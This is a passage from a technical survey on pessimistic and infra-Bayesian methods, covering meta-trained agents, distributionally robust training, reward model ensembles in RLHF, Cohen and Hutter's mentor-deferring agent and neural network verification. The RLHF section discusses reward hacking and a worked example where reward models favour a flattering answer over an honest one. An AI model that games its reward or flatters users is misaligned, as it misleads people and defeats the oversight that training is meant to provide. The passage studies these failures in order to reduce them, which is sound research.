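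The network learns to explore because training counts the reward of the whole episode. In the earlier two-pull example, trying the unknown lever first was worth 1/66 of a win more than pulling the familiar one. A network can discover this only from random wins and losses. It needs about 4,700 tries of each option in that situation before the difference between their average rewards is as large as the standard error of that difference.

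### Moving the cost into training

A trained network does no search when it acts. Ortega and colleagues call its Bayesian updates amortised, meaning that most of the computation happens in advance, during training. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks for two-lever bandits with 20 pulls. One of these networks needs roughly 600,000 multiplications per decision, which is trivial for a laptop, but its training took 100 million steps. An exact planner for a 20-pull bandit whose levers give a reward of 1 or 0 has to evaluate only 8,855 belief states. Meta-training therefore wastes computation on problems that an exact planner can solve, but becomes useful when exact planning is infeasible.

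Training in advance doesn't remove the hardness of the underlying problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's theorem on the limits of advance computation also applies to meta-training, though a small network may still be enough for a particular family of tasks.

How much a network has to learn depends on how many histories it can treat alike. Ten coin flips have 1,024 possible sequences, but a predictor needs to distinguish only 11 counts of heads. Ortega and colleagues point out that when no two histories are equivalent, the number of cases to learn grows exponentially with episode length. Episodes longer than those in training are also a problem, because training does not determine what the network does in them. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) compared several kinds of network, and all of them predicted worse beyond the training length.

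### Comparing trained networks with exact agents

Mikulik and colleagues tested the theory on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten, the network predicted random quantities, such as coin flips, rolls of a three-sided die and normally distributed numbers, and in the other four it played a two-lever bandit. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten networks for each task. The trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the exact Bayesian agents. Networks that started from different random weights behaved differently early in training but converged on the same solution.

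The researchers also asked whether the networks compute in the same way as the exact agents. An exact coin predictor stores two numbers, the counts of heads and tails, and the network has a memory of 64 numbers. The comparison worked as follows:

1. Both agents receive the same inputs.
2. A small additional network learns to translate the trained network's memory into the exact agent's state.
3. On new episodes, the researchers measure how close the translated states are to the real ones, and whether the exact agent gives the same outputs from a translated state as the trained network gives from its own.
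4. They repeat the test in the other direction.

Translating from the network to the exact agent worked very well on both measures. In the other direction, the outputs sometimes differed noticeably. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than they need. For example, the flips heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the exact agent the same counts but may leave the network's memory in two different states, and the counts don't determine which of the two a translator should produce.

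Untrained networks also often scored well on the closeness of the states. A random network's memory tends to reach a different state for every history, so a translator can recover the counts from it even though the network doesn't use them. Only the comparison of outputs distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones, which matters for any attempt to infer beliefs from a network's internal state.

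The experiment covers only small problems with known solutions. In harder ones, the optimal policy may be too complicated for the network to represent, or training may stop before reaching it. Mikulik and colleagues call for further study of what meta-training produces in those cases.

### A proof that other methods fall short

*Bayesian Exploration Networks* (Fellows, Kaplowitz et al., 2024) appears to contradict these results. It proves that existing model-free Bayesian methods, which estimate the values of actions without modelling the environment's transitions, optimise only an approximation and can be arbitrarily far from Bayes-optimal. Some of these methods plan as if the agent's belief will never change, and others as if the agent will know everything after its next action.

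The tiger problem shows what goes wrong with the second assumption. An agent must open one of two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and it can listen first for a small penalty. An agent that knew where the tiger was would never listen. Fellows and colleagues prove that these methods can only produce mixtures of policies that are optimal for an agent with full knowledge, so the resulting agents never listen either.

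The proof does not cover memory-based meta-learning, which Fellows and colleagues discuss separately. They object that the designer needs a known collection of environments to sample from, and that in real applications designers generally cannot specify in advance how every environment might behave.

They also compared their method with a recurrent network trained by an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The task was to search for four victims among eight hazards on a seven-by-seven grid, with a new layout in every episode. The recurrent network did worst of the three methods they tested. The scores added up reward over the course of learning, so the result is evidence that meta-training can be slow, but it doesn't show how good the network would eventually have become.

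### Training for the worst task

Ordinary meta-training maximises an average, so it has to be modified to produce maxmin behaviour. One option is to use the multiplicative-weights procedure with meta-training in place of the Bayesian planner. The earlier example with a thousand environments used 5,500 planner calls. If each call were a training run of 100 million steps, the total would be 550 billion steps.

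Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, adjust the task weights during a single training run instead. Let $F_i(w)$ be the average loss on task $i$ after the network has adapted to it. They solve

$$\min_w \max_i F_i(w) \;=\; \min_w \max_{p} \sum_i p_i F_i(w),$$

where $p$ is a probability distribution over the training tasks. The two sides are equal because the worst distribution can put all its weight on the worst task. At each step, the program samples a few tasks, changes $w$ to reduce the weighted loss, and raises $p_i$ for the sampled tasks in proportion to their losses.

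The networks in this work adapt differently from those above. Their initial weights are trained so that one small adjustment, based on a few examples, gives good results on a new task. A network with memory would be trained for the same objective.

Collins and colleagues prove that if every $F_i$ is convex, the number of samples needed to reach a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the tolerance quadruples the number. For losses that aren't convex, as is generally the case with neural networks, the number grows as $1/\varepsilon^5$, so halving the tolerance multiplies it by 32. In that case, the procedure is only guaranteed to find weights that small changes cannot improve much, and these may be far from the best. The method did better than ordinary meta-learning at fitting sine curves and classifying images from a few examples.

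The objective has the same weakness as a teacher that minimises reward, because a task on which every network has a high loss would receive nearly all the weight. Minimax regret would avoid this, but the designer would have to estimate the best achievable loss for each task.

### Training caution through experience

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the usual objective and changes the network's training experience. It uses separate methods for risk, where the probabilities are known, and ambiguity (Knightian uncertainty).

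For risk, the simulated world reacts to the network's own opinion of each outcome. If action $a$ normally leads to outcome $o$ with probability $T(o \mid a)$, and $\hat V(o)$ is the network's estimate of the outcome's value, the program draws outcomes from

$$\rho(o \mid a) = \frac{T(o \mid a)\, e^{\beta \hat V(o)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A negative $\beta$ makes bad outcomes more common. For small $\beta$, the learned value of an action is approximately the mean of $\hat V$ plus $\beta$ times its variance.

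Suppose an urn contains five green marbles worth 1 each and five red ones worth −1 each. With $\beta = -1$, the chance of drawing red during training rises from 50% to 88%. The network therefore learns a value of −0.76 for the urn instead of 0, and ranks it below an urn of white marbles worth 0 each.

The simulated world acts as nature in a robust MDP, since it picks the outcome after the agent has acted. As $\beta$ goes to minus infinity, nature always picks the worst outcome that has nonzero probability. Values closer to zero keep its choices closer to the real probabilities. In practice, the program draws several candidate outcomes and selects one using the network's estimates. In pilot runs, even taking the more extreme of only two candidates made the agents' behaviour too extreme, so the experiments used the softer rule with $\beta$. In tests on all 66 possible mixtures of ten green,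 red and white marbles, agents trained with $\beta = -1$ usually chose the safe urn, while agents trained with positive $\beta$ took more risks.

The treatment of ambiguity is closer to infra-Bayesianism. Grau-Moya and colleagues define an ambiguity-averse agent as one that holds several priors and values an action by the prior under which it does worst, which is a maxmin rule. Their trained agent does not compute this minimum. They build it in three stages:

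1. They train 20 networks separately on urns with green, red and white marbles. These networks learn the same values for familiar urns but disagree about unfamiliar ones.
2. They train a further network, the meta-policy, which makes the final choice. It learns about the urns through the average and spread of the 20 networks' value estimates for each action. Some of its training urns contain blue marbles, which the 20 networks have never seen.
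3. They test the whole system on urns with yellow marbles, which are new to all the networks.

The meta-policy can't see the colours. If it could, it might learn a rule about blue marbles that would be useless for yellow ones.

When the meta-policy had lost a point for each blue marble, the agent avoided urns with many yellow marbles. When the meta-policy had earned points for blue marbles, the agent sought out the yellow ones. The same pattern appeared in a room where an agent could walk around and collect marbles. The cautious agent left more of the unfamiliar grey marbles behind. It also collected slightly fewer green ones, because it had more marbles to steer around.

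The meta-policy's caution is a learned association between disagreement and loss. This is ordinary Bayesian behaviour, since the urns on which the 20 networks disagreed tended to be bad in training. A designer can make the agent pessimistic by making all the ambiguous training cases bad. But a maxmin agent must evaluate each option by its worst case, which the average and spread of 20 estimates indicate only roughly.

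A classic test by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, which Grau-Moya and colleagues discuss, separates Bayesian agents from maxmin agents. One urn holds five red and five green marbles, and another holds red and green in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer to draw from the known urn whether green or red wins the prize. No single prior over the unknown urn explains both choices, because an agent that expects less than half the marbles there to be green must expect more than half to be red. A maxmin agent that allows for every proportion chooses the known urn both times. The test is not conclusive for a trained network, because a Bayes-optimal network would make the same choices if the unknown urns in its training were always filled mostly with the losing colour.

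### Memory and a curriculum at scale

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, trained an agent with memory, AdA, on automatically selected tasks. AdA acts in simulated three-dimensional worlds with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Hidden rules determine what happens when objects meet. Bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube, for instance, may make both vanish and new objects appear. A training episode consists of one to six attempts at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and the agent keeps its memory between attempts.

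Most random tasks are too hard or too easy for the agent to learn from. One version of AdA's curriculum therefore adapts robust PLR, which trains only on the stored tasks with the highest estimated regret. AdA's version scores a task by the agent's last attempt. By the last of several attempts, the agent has had time to discover the hidden rules, so a task should score lower if its regret comes only from what nobody could know at the start. This partly avoids the problem of the T-shaped mazes, where the teacher chose only tasks with unavoidable regret.

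AdA adapted to new, hand-designed tasks about as quickly as trained human players. A plain recurrent network could not adapt in these worlds at all. AdA used a transformer, a network that can look back at many past steps directly, and its largest versions had over 500 million weights. The theorems about environment design imply that the trained policy would be minimax-regret over the training tasks if the regret estimates were exact and training reached equilibrium. Neither condition is certain for a network of this kind, but AdA shows that a regret-based curriculum and learned adaptation can work together on a very large set of tasks.

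### In-context reinforcement learning

Researchers now usually call this kind of adaptation in-context reinforcement learning, because the network adapts by using its context, a record of recent experience, instead of updating its weights. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to train for it. A network can learn to maximise reward across many environments, as above, or to imitate the recorded behaviour of an existing learning algorithm. The argument for Bayes-optimality applies only to the first, because the second trains the network to match the existing algorithm rather than to maximise reward. The paper reports that such networks generalise remarkably well to tasks unlike those in training, but that researchers have overlooked whether they do so safely.

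Berkes, Taboga and colleagues (2026) say in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning through Bayesian Fusion of Context and Value Prior* that existing methods either can't improve beyond their training distribution or need nearly optimal training data. Their method, SPICE, trains an ensemble of networks to supply a prior over the values of actions, and updates this prior explicitly with Bayes' rule as the agent acts. They prove that its regret grows at the best possible rate in ordinary bandits and finite-horizon MDPs, even after training on poor data, and report that it copes well with changed tasks in their experiments.

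SPICE treats uncertainty as a reason to try an action, whereas Grau-Moya and colleagues' cautious agent learned to avoid uncertain actions. Trying them helps an agent recover from a bad prior when mistakes do little harm, but it could be disastrous in a problem like the trap bandit, where one pull can lose 1,000 units.

The mix of training tasks affects whether a network uses its context. *Connect the Dots* (2026), which trains language models to act on what they have learned about their current environment, analyses a problem with two contexts and two actions. If the two contexts are about equally common in training, a standard learning algorithm converges to a policy that responds to the context. If one is much more common, the network learns to favour the action that suits the common context, whichever context it is in. A network that always took the action suited to 95% of training tasks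 would be right in only 5% of tasks if the proportions were reversed.

A changing environment can make the context misleading. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) observes that a network trained only to predict the next action may repeat its old behaviour after the rewards have changed. Networks that estimate values can give less weight to outdated experience, but they still choose badly if the experience they rely on no longer applies.

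### The limits of the training set

A meta-trained network is reliably robust only in the environments it trained on. Ortega and colleagues note that the derivation assumes realizability, because the task distribution serves as the prior. A wrong mix of tasks does limited damage if the true task is among them. In one of Mikulik and colleagues' bandits, the first lever gave a reward two-thirds of the time on average and the second one-third. If these odds were reversed, an ideal network trained on this bandit would start with the wrong lever but switch after enough losses.

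Environments of a kind that never occurred in training are a more serious problem. An ideal predictor of coins with unknown bias fails on the sequence of ever-longer runs, just as the Bayesian agent described earlier does, because it computes the same probabilities. Worst-case training doesn't help, because it only changes how much each training task counts. The guarantee that Collins and colleagues prove for new tasks covers only mixtures of the training tasks.

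Set-valued hypotheses have limits too, since their guarantees no longer hold when the true environment lies outside the set. But a short description of a set can cover environments that nobody could simulate. Kosoy's hypothesis about every second bit, for example, allows the other bits to be anything, whereas a training program can only supply bits it can produce. Whether the network ignores unfamiliar patterns in those bits after training depends on how it generalises.

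For some sets of environments, a finite list of training environments would be enough, because adding mixtures of them doesn't change a policy's worst case. If nature makes one of two choices at each of 20 steps, without reacting to the agent, about a million environments cover all of nature's random strategies. If nature can react, the list becomes far longer, and a designer would have to use a second network to search for the worst environment, without proof that the search succeeds.

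Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that an agent should also notice when none of its models fits and then fall back on a default, such as stopping. Their agent uses disagreement among its 20 networks as a warning sign. But networks trained on the same tasks can make the same mistake, and such an agent would then carry on as if the situation were familiar.

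## Adding pessimism to the training of large models

A developer can train an existing large language model to maximise the worst case over a few reward models, world models or mixes of training data. This is the least exact way to approximate an infra-Bayesian agent, but most versions add little computation.

Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, to these comparisons. The language model is the policy $\pi$, and it learns to write answers $y$ to prompts $x$ that maximise

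$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it penalises the policy for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

After enough training, the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse, for example by becoming wordy or repetitive. This is called reward hacking or overoptimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as decision-making under model misspecification. Realizability fails here, as it can for environments, because the reward model doesn't match what people value.

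### Two ways to take a worst case

Suppose a developer trains $k$ reward models $R_1, \dots, R_k$ instead of one. The simplest pessimistic rule scores each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by the lowest reward any of the models gives it, $\min_i R_i(x,y)$. The policy then gains nothing when only some of the models overrate an answer.

A softer rule comes from Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. An adversary replaces the believed distribution $p$ over an answer's score with another distribution $Q$, and pays a price $\tau$ for each unit of KL divergence between them:

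$$\min_Q \big[\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big] = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

The worst $Q$ comes from multiplying the probability of each score $r$ by $e^{-r/\tau}$ and rescaling the results to add up to one. Grau-Moya and colleagues reweighted outcomes in the same way to train cautious networks. The rule gives the mean score when $\tau$ is very large and the minimum as $\tau$ approaches zero.

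The developer can also set a limit $\rho$ on the divergence instead of a price. The set of allowed distributions is then a divergence ball, and the worst average score in it is

$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[r] = \max_{\tau>0}\big[-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\tau}] - \tau\rho\big].$$

The right-hand side, called the dual, replaces a search over all distributions in the ball with a search over the single number $\tau$. The worst case is again an average that gives extra weight to the low scores.

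Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak essay. Three reward models score an honest answer 3, 2 and 4, and a flattering answer 5, 5 and 1.

| Rule | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.00 | 3.67 | Flattering |
| Soft worst case, τ = 10 | 2.97 | 3.48 | Flattering |
| Soft worst case, τ = 1 | 2.69 | 2.06 | Honest |
| Minimum | 2.00 | 1.00 | Honest |

At $\tau = 1$, the adversary's weights on the flattering answer's scores are 0.018, 0.018 and 0.965, so their weighted average is 1.14. The divergence from equal weights is 0.92, and adding this penalty gives the 2.06 in the table. The worst average in a ball of radius 0.92 is therefore 1.14. A ball of radius 1.10 (the logarithm of 3) or more contains every possible weighting, so its worst case is the lowest score.

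Another common rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues show that this equals the soft worst case if the scores follow a normal distribution and the multiple is $1/(2\tau)$. For other distributions, the rule can be too pessimistic. At $\tau = 0.5$, it gives the flattering answer a value of 0.11, which is lower than all three of that answer's scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule for small ensembles, which contain too little information for a finer estimate. With five models, though, even the variance has a typical error of about 71%.

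The designer has to choose pessimism, because uncertainty about rewards does not by itself require it. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version of the formula with the signs reversed, $+\tau\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\tau}]$, which raises the value of answers the models disagree about.

These rules also take the worst case separately for each answer, as in a rectangular robust MDP. Suppose one reward model gives 5 to short answers and 1 to long ones, and another does the reverse. A policy that writes short and long answers equally often has an average reward of 3 under either model, but taking the minimum for each answer gives every answer a reward of 1. The training objective therefore treats the true preferences as if they could change from one answer to the next.

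### Experiments with ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. In place of human judges, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, which could score any answer, and treated its scores as the true quality. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and in some experiments the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels with different random seeds.

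In the first test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and returned the one with the highest score. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result for a single reward model. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not.

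In the second test, reinforcement learning changed the language model itself. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, the KL penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which made the final answers noticeably worse.

An ensemble of five requires training five reward models and running all of them on every answer. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists this extra computation as a common drawback of ensembles. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces it by giving one network three output heads. In its experiments, that network performed about as well as three separate reward models and needed one pass through the training data instead of three.

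Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also avoids separate reward models, by training the language model directly on the comparisons. The trained model implies a score for every answer. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum of the scores implied by several such models. The final policy solves an RLHF problem without the developer having to run RLHF.

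Ensembles give no protection against errors that all their members make. If all three reward models had given the flattering answer a 5, every rule in the table would also have given it a 5. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that members share errors even when they had different pretraining. It also cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving, who used disagreement within an ensemble to decide which comparisons people should label next. This worked no better than choosing at random, so disagreement may be a poor measure of how uncertain reward models' scores are. Hahami and colleagues cite evidence that taking the minimum score can do worse than taking the mean when an ensemble is too small or its members are too similar.

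*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a different signal to make the choice among many sampled answers more cautious. The signal is based on a method that normally encourages exploration, in which a network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network and makes its largest errors on unfamiliar inputs. The proofs cover linear and two-layer networks in a setting that the paper describes as a simplified abstraction.

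### Worst cases over the training data

A developer can also keep one reward model and take the worst case over the data. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train the reward model to minimise

$$\max_{D:\,d(D,D_0)\le\rho} \;\mathbb{E}_{D}[\text{loss}],$$

where $D_0$ is the distribution of the training comparisons and $d$ is the total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They apply similar objectives to DPO and to the training of the policy.

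The program draws a small batch of comparisons, finds the worst allowed weights for them and takes an ordinary training step with those weights, so it never has to construct the ball. In a batch of ten with $\rho = 0.2$, it drops the two easiest comparisons and triples the weight of the hardest. With $\rho = 1$, it trains only on the hardest. The table shows how accurately reward models built on a language model with 2 billion parameters pick the better of two answers on the RewardBench test.

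| Radius ρ | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy on reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 | 66.8 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 68.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 71.4 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 52.1 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 44.7 |

The best average from robust training is only 0.6 points above the average from ordinary training, and each figure has a standard error of about half a point. The gain on reasoning is larger, but accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. Mandal and colleagues say it is unclear why robust training should help with reasoning in particular.

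The paper attributes the collapse at large radii to requiring robustness against too many shifts. Wrong labels may also contribute, because mislabelled comparisons tend to look hard, and a large radius puts most of the weight on hard comparisons. DPO tolerated large radii better. At $\rho = 1$, its accuracy rose from 60.9% to 64.5% on held-out data from the training source, but fell from 69.2% to 64.5% on one of the two tests from other sources.

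If the reward model is linear in fixed features, the method comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case loss after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in each. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about 16 times as many comparisons. For neural networks, Mandal and colleagues expect the method to converge only to a point that small changes can't improve.

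Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, apply the approach to mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. They group the problems by how often the model currently solves them, and solve

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_b q_b L_b(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L_b$ is its average loss on group $b$ and $q_b$ is the weight of that group. A bandit version of multiplicative weights adjusts $q$ during training, much as the procedure for turning a Bayesian planner into a maxmin planner adjusts its prior. Panaganti and colleagues show that the exponential weights amount to optimising a soft worst case over the groups.

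In one study, adding pessimism to training increased the share of problems that models solved in at least one of eight attempts. Compared with ordinary training, the relative gains were 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0% for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. A separate method, which gives harder problems more attempts without raising the average number, gave similar gains of 10.6%, 10.6% and 9.2%. Spending more effort on difficult problems may therefore explain much of the benefit, whether or not training optimizes for the worst case.

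Impossible problems do less harm here than impossible levels do in environment design with a reward-minimising teacher. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so the extra weight on the problem wastes computation but does not reward inaction.

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) takes the worst case over segments of each response, which gives more weight to the difficult parts of an answer. Adding this robust objective to the method raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on the mathematics test MATH-500 and by 2.7 points on the programming test LiveCodeBench.

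### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

All of these methods need a particular set of models or data that the developer can actually train on. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, start from an idealised agent with a countable list of world models, each of which may depend on the whole history. The agent updates its probabilities for these models by Bayes' rule. At each step, it takes the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, and follows the policy

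$$\arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V(\pi,\nu\mid h),$$

where $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ is this set of models and $h$ is the history so far. If four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03, an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ plans for the worst of the first three and ignores the fourth.

Pessimism makes the agent explore too little, so it also has a mentor, such as a person, who can choose actions for it. At each step the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if the mentor seems likely to earn considerably more reward than the agent's own pessimistic plan guarantees, or if that plan guarantees none. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least about as much reward as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

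The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as a catastrophe that the designers can't define. For an event $E$, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true environment. The proof constructs an alternative model that makes the same predictions as the true environment until $E$ happens, so no earlier observation can distinguish them, and predicts zero reward from then on. The constant $c_E$ is the prior probability of this alternative divided by $w(\mu)$. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep the alternative in the set, every policy that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

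The required threshold can be very high. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to plan over models that cover 99.99999% of its beliefs. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long initial period of following the mentor would lower the threshold by raising the probability of the true environment.

The theorem assumes realizability. The agent's list must also include all world models within some limit on running time and memory, so that the list contains an alternative for every event a program can detect within roughly that limit. Learning such a broad class is infeasible if cryptography is sound, and the agent also has to solve a maxmin planning problem at every step. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is tractable only for very simple model classes. The performance results also lack finite time bounds, because in general environments the agent may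 fall into a trap.

### What carries over from infra-Bayesianism

All of these methods can make an agent avoid options whose value depends on one optimistic model. But they don't keep the infra-Bayesian update rule, which makes an agent stick to a good plan. Cohen and Hutter's agent, for example, applies Bayes' rule to each model and then judges its options by the worst case from that point on.

Such an agent can abandon a good plan halfway, as the workshop manager did after applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. Suppose the agent thinks the machine is equally likely to be worn or sound, with $\beta = 0.95$ and no mentor. A red light raises the probability that it is worn to 0.83, but the hypothesis that it is sound stays in the set, so the agent switches from the overhaul to half speed. A Bayesian with the same beliefs would carry out the overhaul and earn 0.67 on average.

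An ensemble of reward models also loses the guarantee over a stated set of environments. A partial hypothesis such as "every second bit is zero" specifies exactly which environments it covers. Five reward models trained from different random seeds are only a sample of what training can produce, and there is no guarantee that any of them will give a low score to a new kind of bad answer. Cohen and Hutter's theorem holds because their list of models is certain to include one that predicts disaster.

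Robust training on data does use a stated set, but the set is narrow. The ball used by Mandal and colleagues covers shifts in the distribution of prompts or comparisons. It does not cover errors in the reward model when the policy trains against it, or the ways people might respond to what the model does. The groups used by Panaganti and colleagues change as the model improves, so the worst case refers to a different set of problems at each stage of training.

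### Could an infra-Bayesian method compete with language models?

In 2025, infra-Bayesian researchers and others publicly discussed adding pessimism to the training of large models. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, had proposed developing safer kinds of AI to give leading laboratories something to switch to. One of several routes was to scale up infra-Bayesianism, which he said would need a groundbreaking implementation.

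Cole Wyeth, a theoretical computer scientist, replied that any version able to compete with language models would probably be a change to the loss function or optimiser used in fine-tuning, or to the scaffold, the software around the model. Wyeth's first reason was that pretraining already produces networks that learn patterns from their context, so it is hard to see what infra-Bayesianism would add to pure prediction. The second was that theorems for environments without traps have little to do with making a language-model agent safe. *LLM in-context learning as (approximating) Solomonoff induction* (Wyeth, June 2025) describes a one-week experiment exploring the idea behind the first reason.

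If Wyeth is right, few of the theorems would transfer, and developers would mainly borrow the principle of pessimism under uncertainty. Wyeth cited Cohen's work as an example of this approach. The 2025 and 2026 methods described above fit that prediction, since they change training objectives and rely on robust optimisation instead of infra-Bayesian theorems.

Demski thought this view was too narrow, and suggested that other neural architectures close to current ones might avoid training whole chains of reasoning on a reward signal. They would work more like model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of its environment and plans with it. This could make them more transparent, though Demski called the idea very speculative. Wyeth agreed that it was possible in principle but doubted that such a system could quickly catch up with language models. Wyeth also expected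 it to be less transparent by default, though an architecture inspired by infra-Bayesianism might be an exception.

Kosoy rejected the premise and does not usually consider a safer language-model agent a viable route to aligned AI. Kosoy thinks researchers need a theory of agents before they can judge which approaches are promising, much as information theory supports the design of communication systems. The disagreement was partly about time. Wyeth was considering a scenario with about two years left, whereas Kosoy thought it more likely than not that more than 15 years remained. Kosoy also doubted that any method would reduce the risk much within two years.

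Kosoy declined to discuss heuristic implementations of infra-Bayesianism in public, calling the subject "exfohazardous", meaning that spreading the information could be dangerous. Wyeth accepted this but saw no way for the conversation to progress without discussing them.

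## Checking whether a trained network has the structure

Environment design, meta-learning and pessimistic fine-tuning can all produce a network that behaves cautiously. Calling such a network infra-Bayesian could mean that its policy earns at least a stated amount in every environment of a stated set, that it chooses among options as a maxmin agent would, or that its internal activity encodes a set of environments and its choices depend on that set. A network can meet the guarantee without representing the environments. For example, a network that refuses every bet is guaranteed to lose nothing on a coin of unknown bias, even if it has no representation of the coin.

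### Refuting a guarantee and proving one

A tester can refute a guarantee by finding one environment in which the policy gets too little reward. A proof has to cover every environment in the set, which can be NP-hard even for a fixed policy if the set is convex and links what can happen in one state to what can happen in another.

The same asymmetry appears in neural network verification, where a program tries to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a region. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports tests on image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million weights. In these tests, a quick attack produced all the counterexamples, and only the proofs needed a slower search.

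Many of these networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once a verifier fixes which units are on, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can check the property quickly. But thirty units have over a billion on-off patterns. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and co-authors introduced a verifier that puts off splitting the problem into cases as long as possible, and applied it to a prototype system for avoiding aircraft collisions. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) credits the Reluplex paper with proving, by reduction from 3-SAT, that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete.

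A small network can encode a logic problem as a verification problem, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$" fails only when $x_3$ is 1 and the other two are 0. A unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_1 - x_2)$ outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The network has one such unit per clause, and two more per variable to reject values between 0 and 1. The verifier then has to decide whether some input makes all these checks equal 0, since any such input solves the logic problem.

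Practical verifiers avoid checking most of the on-off patterns by computing bounds. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a layer computes the sum and the difference of two inputs, each between −1 and 1. Both results lie between −2 and 2, so a verifier that tracks only intervals bounds their total between −4 and 4. The total is actually twice the first input, so it must lie between −2 and 2. Better methods keep track of how the results are related. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the region and computes new bounds for each piece. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), one graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

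In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, settled 3,108. The largest network had 138 million weights, and the two networks in the benchmark devoted to vision transformers had at most 76,000. By comparison, the largest versions of DeepMind's AdA agent had over 500 million.

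Difficulty depends on more than size. One of the competition's benchmarks came from 60,000 checks of whether six image classifiers keep their answers when every pixel changes slightly. Each check had a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 2,994 reached it without an answer, using nearly 35 days of computing in total.

The competition problems closest to verifying a policy involve controllers for systems with two to six state variables. The verifier has to show that if the system starts in a safe region, the controller keeps it there on the next step. The same argument applies to every later step, so one check covers a run of any length. A designer could cover a set of environments by treating an unknown constant in the dynamics as an extra input, but each extra input enlarges the region to search.

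### Computing the worst case of a recurrent policy

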